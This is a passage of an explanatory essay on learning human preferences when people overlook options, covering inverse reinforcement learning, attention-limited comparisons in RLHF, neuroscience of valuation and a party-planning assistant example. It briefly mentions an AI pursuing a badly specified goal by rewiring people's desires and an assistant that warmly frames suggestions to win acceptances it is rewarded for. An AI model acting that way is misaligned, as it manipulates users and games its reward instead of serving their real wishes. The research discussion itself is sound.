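Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated them in small grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she was considering, and a robot used it to infer how much she minded lava and longer routes. Regret measures how much worse the robot then did than a robot that knew which routes she had considered, so negative regret means the error helped.

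| Class | Routes the robot thinks she considered | Did she consider the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of those she did | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of those she did, and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of those she did, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of those she did, and more | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of those she did, and others | No | 2.059 |

B3 did by far the most harm on average. Suppose a person considers two terrible routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the other route and contains only shorter, safer alternatives to hers, her route is the worst on the list, so the robot wrongly infers that she prefers longer routes with more lava.

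The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. Each class had only 24 cases, and a single disaster accounted for about half of the total regret in B3. The ranking of the classes therefore depends more on the explanation of how B3 can go wrong than on the exact averages.

A1 and A2 are mirror images, in that swapping the robot's set of options with the person's turns one into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each pair of sets is as likely one way round as the other. Under these conditions, the swap turns every harmful error into an equally helpful one. The second condition is unlikely to hold for real people, because a robot that lists every possible action will usually list more than the person considered.

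They suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a large set of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This sensibly protects against the worst cases, but it does not help when a person overlooks the best option. The program that watched the cook assumed she had considered every option, and it inferred the opposite of her real preference. The peanut robot made the same mistake, which belongs to class B2.

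B2 is usually milder than B3 because the robot's list contains everything the person considered, including the options she rejected as worse. But if she considered only one option, as the peanut shopper did, she rejected nothing, and her choice can be the worst on the robot's list. People who act on the first idea that comes to mind, like many of Klein's fire commanders, would be especially easy to misread in this way.

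Another simulation gave the person a more realistic bias. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she had to cross lava, but the robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided both the lava and the goal. This mistake about a single route led to a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2.

A robot can recognize that its list is wrong when the person does something that isn't on it. It can then fall back on a safe course of action or ask her what she was choosing between. But when she overlooks something on the list, the robot can't tell this from her behaviour.

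### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Overlooked options are one case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of her biases and oversights. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

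p(R) = π

and has to work out both p and R. For any reward function there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all.

A cook who makes pasta every night might want pasta and be good at getting it, or hate pasta and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. She might also have no preference and make pasta mechanically, or love lentil soup but never think of it. Observing her in more situations does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

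Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The explanation that a person wants nothing and acts mechanically is about as short as a description of her behaviour can be. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify her biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine and chocolate, so a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

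We cannot even distinguish a reward function from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour. If a planner p and a reward function R explain the behaviour, so does the reverse of p paired with the reverse of R. Describing the reversed pair takes only a few extra symbols.

The proof that some absurd explanations are simple is solid, provided that the programming language is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that every sensible explanation is more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments, such as that people disagree about what counts as rational.

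This result is consistent with the successes in economics. Manzini and Mariotti can recover a unique ranking because they assume that people choose the best option they notice. Someone with the opposite ranking who always chose the worst option she noticed would produce the same choice frequencies in every choice set, so the observer can rule her out only by assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting sensibly on one's wants. People constantly make them when judging what others want, and their judgments often agree, which suggests that they share many of the same assumptions. When the considered options are unknown, the most useful assumptions seem to be that people choose well among the options they consider, and that their attention changes in limited, predictable ways when the available options change. Both are plausible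 for a choice of dinner, but the first is weaker for difficult choices, where people can consider an option carefully and still misjudge it.

Information about how a person reached her decision can also help, if the observer knows how to interpret it. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Both motives lead to the same action, but through different calculations. An observer who could inspect her calculation might work out which motive she had, but would need to know which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

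*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when inverse reinforcement learning is used only to imitate someone, the system can use a false account of what she wants as long as it helps with the imitation. An imitator of the cook would accurately make pasta on 63% of evenings, but this would not help her have risotto more often.

### Comparisons made with limited attention

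Showing someone two options and asking which she prefers makes it much less likely that she overlooks one of them. She can still overlook the difference between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this problem in the comparisons that developers use to train AI systems. In his model,

log-odds of choosing option 1 = η + α × Δ

where Δ is how much better option 1 would seem after careful thought, α is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is any tendency to pick option 1 regardless of its merits, for example because it comes first.

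If η is zero, a difference of 0.2 with full attention (α = 1) gives log-odds of 0.2, so people choose the better option 55% of the time. A difference of 2 with a tenth of the attention (α = 0.1) gives the same percentage. The same votes could therefore come from two answers that are almost equally good, or from a pair in which one answer contains a serious error that is hard to spot.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In the example below, A is the best option and C the worst. The numbers are invented, but the pair B and C gets ten times as much attention as the pair A and C, as in Xing's example.

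| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds for the better option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a single score and assumes that the log-odds of people choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the model ranks the options by their average share of votes. A gets 52.5% on average and B gets 54.9%, mostly because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The model therefore ranks B first, and collecting more votes does not correct the ranking.

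This pattern is detectable. If single scores could explain the votes, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to the log-odds for A over C. In the table, they add up to 0.6, but the log-odds for A over C are 0.1. Xing found mismatches like this, larger than chance would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. This is good evidence that no single score per model explains the votes, but it does not show that attention is the reason, because combining votes from people with different tastes can also produce such mismatches.

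One response is to direct people's attention instead of trying to infer it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot chooses which features of two possible movements a person should attend to, then asks which movement she prefers. It ignores the other features when it interprets her answer. This makes the answer easier to interpret, but the robot still assumes that she attended to the features it chose.

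The record can also leave out things the person did notice. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider experts such as doctors, whose decisions may look poor because the data lack something they saw at the time. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. Researchers could apply the same idea to consideration sets by finding the fewest options a person must have overlooked for her choices to make sense. The result would be a hypothesis to check with her, since the simplest explanation may not be the true one.

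### Other evidence of what a person considered

A record of which dishes the cook thought of would make her preference for risotto obvious. She thinks of both risotto and pasta on 27 of 100 evenings, and makes risotto every time. On the 63 evenings when she makes pasta, she has not thought of risotto, so the observer would only have to set those evenings aside.

Response times give a little of this information. People usually take longer to choose between options that are close in value, as they did with the foods in Bakkour and colleagues' experiment. In a data set of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times revealed something about the size of a difference that single answers did not. But if the cook quickly decides on pasta, she may strongly prefer it or may not have thought of anything else. Response times are most useful when the observer knows that the person compared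 the two options.

Eye movements are more useful when the options are in view. If the peanut shopper never looked towards the cheap pack, a robot with an eye tracker could leave that pack out of the sum in its formula. But looking at an option does not prove that a person considered it, since bright packaging attracts the eye by itself. In Xing's perceptual data, gaze acted like the term η, shifting people's choices independently of which option was better. Eye movements also reveal little about options that a person recalls, such as risotto, because those options are not there to look at.

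For recalled options, the most direct evidence is what people report. These reports can be incomplete or mistaken, like the lists in the dinner experiments, but they can still be useful. Suppose the cook correctly reports every evening when she had both dishes in mind, but also claims to have thought of risotto on some evenings when only pasta occurred to her. The observer would still reach the right conclusion unless she made this mistake on more than 43% of those evenings, because the false reports would then outnumber the 27 true ones.

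## What this means for giving an AI human preferences

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help plan her mother's birthday party. She has thought of holding it at a restaurant or in her own garden. The assistant can list hundreds of other plans in seconds, but to recommend one, it has to estimate how much she would like something she hasn't thought of. Her past choices are poor evidence about such plans, since she may never have considered similar ones.

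### The case for studying the brain

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people do not really know what they want, and that studying how the brain produces wanting might help solve this problem. In his survey of the neuroscience of motivation, which drew heavily on a book by Glimcher, he wrote that how people edit their choice sets was still poorly understood. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) asked how the brain chooses which possible actions to consider, and listed this among the problems that neuroscientists were only beginning to address.

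They wanted the answers because a very powerful AI might pursue a badly specified goal very efficiently. If its goal were to satisfy as many human desires as possible, for example, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. So its designers would have to specify human values well, and they could not simply ask people what those values are. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, men chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

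Muehlhauser and Helm recommended aiming at what people would want under better conditions. The best-known version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. By this standard, a plan the woman overlooked can still matter, because she might have thought of it if she had known more or had more time.

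A utility function assigns a value to every outcome, and people often choose as if they had no consistent one. In a 2012 post, *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser suggested that the model-based system may have one, but that the habitual and Pavlovian systems hide it because they also influence choice. If so, an AI might be able to extrapolate from that function.

This would change how a computer should learn from inconsistent choices. In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen described algorithms that treat inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed attributing them to the other valuation systems, and using neuroscience to predict when they will occur. For example, if the woman books the usual restaurant out of habit, the computer would give that booking less weight than one she had thought about carefully.

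The post acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system uses a coherent utility function. The evidence on option generation adds another difficulty, because it suggests that people work out values for a few options in a particular context, but not that the brain stores a rule for valuing everything else. Even if the assistant removed the influence of habit from the woman's choice between the restaurant and the garden, it would still have a comparison of only two plans.

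### Love and friendship

Muehlhauser wrote that he might, on reflection, accept an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences as his values and reject the output of the other two systems. Yudkowsky was suspicious because this would make CEV much easier. He imagined someone then objecting that love and friendship were actually in the other two systems.

Some readers of *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* recognized the worry from their own experience. One wrote that strong emotional inhibitions had kept them from doing anything ugly, and wondered whether these inhibitions came only from habit and instinct. Another found no objection to killing a million people to save a million and ten when they considered only the arithmetic. Their resistance seemed to come from an urge to avoid something unpleasant, though they called this weak evidence because it came from introspection.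 A third suspected that people get much of their fun from instinctive actions, so a world built to match their plans might not be enjoyable.

The worry also applies to option generation. Suppose the woman's brother drinks too much and has spoiled two family parties. Her mother would probably enjoy the evening more without him, but it has never occurred to the woman to leave him out. An assistant that ranked every possible guest list by how much the guests would enjoy the party might put a list without him at the top. If it treated her inviting him as mere habit, it would ignore her loyalty to him.

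A better evaluation might include that loyalty. The woman could imagine her brother's hurt and her own guilt, and reject the idea on those grounds. Discarding the filter would then lose nothing, because the same values would still affect her judgment. The risk is greatest for values that work mainly by preventing people from thinking of certain options.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that love sometimes works this way. He discussed a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams argued that if the man's motive for saving her includes the thought that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many". On this view, caring about someone partly means not weighing certain options, and an AI that evaluated every option would be wrong about what the man valued.

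Habit and custom can also exclude options for bad reasons. In a family where only men make speeches, the woman may never think of giving one, although she would love to. If an AI assumed that she wanted to exclude every option she doesn't think of, it would preserve this custom along with her loyalty to her brother. It therefore needs some way to tell which options she would want to keep excluding.

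### Unwelcome, welcome and undecided options

The woman might reject an option she has not considered, welcome it, or have no preference about it yet. She behaves the same way in each case, but the assistant should draw different conclusions.

She would reject the idea of leaving out her brother. She has not considered it, which here fits her values, so the assistant should plan for him to come. It can still help with the problem by suggesting a lunch instead of an evening party, or by arranging his lift home. It should not assume that she has weighed his feelings against everyone else's enjoyment, since she may never have compared them.

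She would welcome the idea of inviting her mother's oldest school friend, who moved abroad twenty years ago, but she hasn't thought of the friend because nothing has reminded her. The assistant should not conclude that she would rather leave the friend out. If she has asked it to sort old photographs and the friend appears in dozens of them, it has a good reason to suggest the invitation.

Now suppose the assistant could produce a birthday toast in an imitation of her late father's voice. She may have no preference about this. It might strike her as a lovely surprise or a horrible one, depending on whether she first hears it described as a message from her father or as a computer's imitation of him. If so, the assistant has no existing preference to infer, and it should describe the idea plainly, avoid recommending it and give her time to think. The experiment with the photographs suggests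 that even a confident explanation of her answer would not show that she had held the preference all along. If two fair descriptions lead her to opposite answers, the assistant should treat her as undecided.

In practice, the assistant will often be unsure whether an idea would be welcome. Suppose it starts by giving equal odds that she would welcome or reject inviting the friend. Suppose also that she would have failed to think of the invitation with 70% probability if she would welcome it and 95% if she would reject it. These numbers are invented, but people clearly do overlook many things they would like. Since she has not mentioned the friend, the probability that she would welcome the invitation becomes

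0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%

So her silence is only weak evidence against the idea. If a welcome suggestion is worth 10 units to her and an unwelcome one annoys her by 1 unit, suggesting it is worth 0.42 × 10 − 0.58 × 1 = 3.6 units on average.

By the same calculation, the assistant should not suggest excluding her brother. If there is a 2% chance she would welcome the idea, and hearing it would otherwise harm her by 5 units, the expected value of raising it is 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.7 units. The suggestion can do harm even if she rejects it, because she may have preferred not to think about it.

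The calculation does not work for the imitation of her father, because it assumes that she already has a preference that the suggestion would reveal. A persuasive assistant could make her more likely to say yes just by describing the idea more warmly, and it would have a reason to do so if its designers rewarded it for acceptances.

### Comparing options that someone else supplies

AI developers often avoid having to guess which options people considered by supplying the options themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers that a language model has written. For its InstructGPT models in 2022, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred. OpenAI then trained the language model to be more likely to produce answers with high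 scores.

Developers now combine this method with others. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model in 2025 largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, but it also used models of human preferences for more general requests. No program can check whether a plan for a birthday party is good, so training on that kind of request still depends on a person's judgment or a model's prediction of that judgment.

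When the options are on the screen, researchers know which ones the rater could choose from. If one of the answers mentions the school friend and the rater reads it, researchers do not have to guess whether the rater forgot her. People can also recognize good options that they could not have produced. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, without anyone having to demonstrate one.

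With this method, the model comes up with the options instead of the rater. If each answer has a 1% chance of suggesting the school friend, a rater who sees four answers will come across the idea only about 4% of the time. Her rankings can't directly show how much she likes an idea she never sees. The reward model may still give it a sensible score by generalizing from similar ideas, but no rater has checked that score.

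Comparisons also cannot show which options a rater would not have considered on her own. If one answer suggests leaving the brother out and another suggests serving no alcohol, she has to consider both. Her choice shows which she prefers after reading both, but not that she would rather nobody had suggested leaving him out. And unless she can reject every answer, ranking one above another doesn't show that she would accept either.

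Asking raters to compare the toast in her father's voice with another option may also create the preference it records. A rater who quickly picks the toast over a slideshow and a rater who has wanted such a recording for years each add one vote for it. Asking again later, with a different description, would help distinguish them. The rater is also usually not the user, and the woman may not share the average rater's feelings about imitations of the dead.

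Training on comparisons can then narrow what the model proposes. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that it made a language model's answers less varied. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues attributed part of this to raters' tendency to favour familiar text. This resembles the finding that common options come to mind more easily. An assistant trained this way might suggest the restaurant and the garden too, when the woman most needed help with the plans she had missed.

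Developers could partly correct this by asking for more varied answers and letting people write in their own. They could also record when a rater loves an answer they wouldn't have thought of, to distinguish preferences for overlooked options from preferences for familiar ones.

### Byrnes's model of proposing and assessing

In a series of posts from 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a model of the brain that separates producing thoughts from assessing them. The model divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem acquires its knowledge during life, while the steering subsystem's reactions are largely innate.

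In the model, part of the cortex generates a thought, such as holding the party in the garden. Other parts of the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, predict how the steering subsystem would react to what the thought involves. They might predict pleasure at the sight of the family together and discomfort if it rains. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as pain or hunger, into a verdict. The thought persists and can lead to action if the verdict is good; otherwise it fades and another replaces it. Later experience corrects the assessors, and the part of the cortex that generates thoughts learns to produce ones that tend to receive good verdicts.

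Several findings fit this account. Klein's fire commanders typically imagined one action and looked for another only if they saw a problem with it. Rich and Wallis found that activity in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex alternated between representing the value of one picture and the value of another, as it might if the brain assessed one thought at a time. Under this model, past reward should also affect what comes to mind, because the generator learns from earlier evaluations. The months experiments found a small effect of this kind.

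Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the model. Some researchers think that separate neurons encode the values of several goods at once. Byrnes could reply that a single thought can contain a comparison of two goods, but that would make the model harder to test. The model's claim that the cortex learns nearly everything during life also conflicts with Graziano and Aflalo's controversial proposal that the motor cortex contains ready-made natural actions. Researchers have not yet found clear evidence that damage or drugs can impair only proposing in one group of people and only assessing in another.

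The model also leaves much unexplained about which actions people evaluate. It includes a generator that proposes actions, but doesn't explain why the generator proposes the garden before the school friend. To explain that, the model would need a detailed account of the generator, including how memory, surroundings and other people affect it. So far, the evidence supports the model better as a broad description of how people move from one thought to the next than as an explanation of what they think of first.

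If the model is right, it strengthens Yudkowsky's worry. A later reader of *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* loosely matched the model-based system to Byrnes's learning subsystem and the Pavlovian system to his steering subsystem. In that reader's view, only the steering subsystem supplies value directly, and abstract ideas of what is good develop around its signals. An AI that kept only the woman's model of the world would then know a great deal about parties but have no reason to prefer one guest over another.

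### Learning preferences from brain recordings

Researchers have begun to learn people's preferences from recordings of their brains. In 2014, Alec Smith and colleagues scanned people who were looking at foods without choosing between them, and used the recordings to predict their choices better than chance. In principle, the assistant could use this method to show the woman ideas she had never considered and measure her brain's response.

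Brain recordings sometimes contain information that people's ratings do not. In 2012, Gregory Berns and Sara Moore reported that activity in teenagers' ventral striatum as they listened to little-known songs correlated with the songs' later sales, while the teenagers' ratings did not. But a correlation with other people's purchases does not show that the recordings revealed what each teenager really wanted.

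Other experiments use brain signals as feedback for machines. In 2017, Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had people watch a robot sort objects into two groups. The robot corrected some of its choices when it detected the electrical signal the brain produces when a person notices an error. In 2025, Julia Santaniello and colleagues used light-based measurements of blood oxygen in the brain to estimate how well a robot or game-playing program was performing. Both methods measure a person's response to something the machine has already done, so they do not reveal what the person would have suggested instead.

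To learn which options someone considered, researchers would have to decode her thoughts. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues came closer by reconstructing the gist of stories that people heard or silently imagined. Each of the three participants first spent about 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories, and the method failed when they did not cooperate. An assistant helping to plan a birthday could not reasonably ask for that much effort. The woman might also object if it recorded a passing thought about leaving out her brother, especially if it mistook the thought for a wish.

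### Whether neural detail is necessary

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer have argued that economics needs no evidence from the brain, because its theories are only about choices. An AI developer might similarly argue that an assistant only has to predict which party the woman would prefer, regardless of how her neurons produce that preference.

*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) takes the opposite view. It describes values as the inputs to the process that generates decisions, and preferences as regularities we observe in the resulting actions. Its best guess is that the inputs are valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience, which it links to how well the brain predicts what happens. It concludes that we need to understand valence and the process that generates decisions in order to understand human values, which makes this a problem for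 neuroscience.

One reader objected that a process may be harder to model than what it produces. For example, predicting people by observing them is much easier than working everything out from evolution. The author agreed that modelling the process was harder, but expected methods based on observed behaviour to fail eventually. The author thought some preferences are hidden only because we lack data, and that we might discover them by looking earlier in the process that generates them.

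That reply is reasonable for the invitation to the school friend, because the woman feels affection for people from her mother's past before anyone suggests the invitation. But the assistant could discover that affection without recording neurons, by using the photographs or asking her who has mattered to her mother. Brain recordings would still require assumptions, since someone has to decide whether a signal means that she wants something, fears it or is only paying attention to it.

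The most useful evidence for building an assistant may therefore come from psychology. Habit, common examples and moral norms affect which actions people think of, and people think of only a few. A developer who knows this can avoid treating every omission as a rejection, even without knowing which neurons are involved. Neuroscience could still help to choose between psychological theories that predict the same behaviour. For example, it could help to determine whether people never think of immoral acts or reject them very quickly.

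### Whether preferences are the right target

A different objection is that an AI should not aim at preferences at all. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people they affect would agree on. A good human party planner, for instance, would not urge a client to exclude a relative just because that option scored higher, and she would ask before using a dead man's voice.

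Norms of this kind work better than a ranking of outcomes in the cases of the brother and the father's voice. An assistant can use them to decide which suggestions to avoid and when to ask, even if it cannot estimate the woman's preferences. But it still has to learn her tastes to know whether she would rather have the party in the garden or invite the school friend. The people who agree on the norms can also overlook options as easily as she can.

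*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* also rejects preferences as the basic target, but looks for something more fundamental in the brain. Another reader accepted that the brain might use valence as a common measure for most decisions, but denied that valence is what we mean by human values. The reader argued that we want an AI to learn about things such as taste and intention, which exist at a higher level of description. The woman wants her mother to have a happy birthday with the family around her, but an assistant that aimed only to produce good feelings in the woman's own brain could succeed without holding a party.
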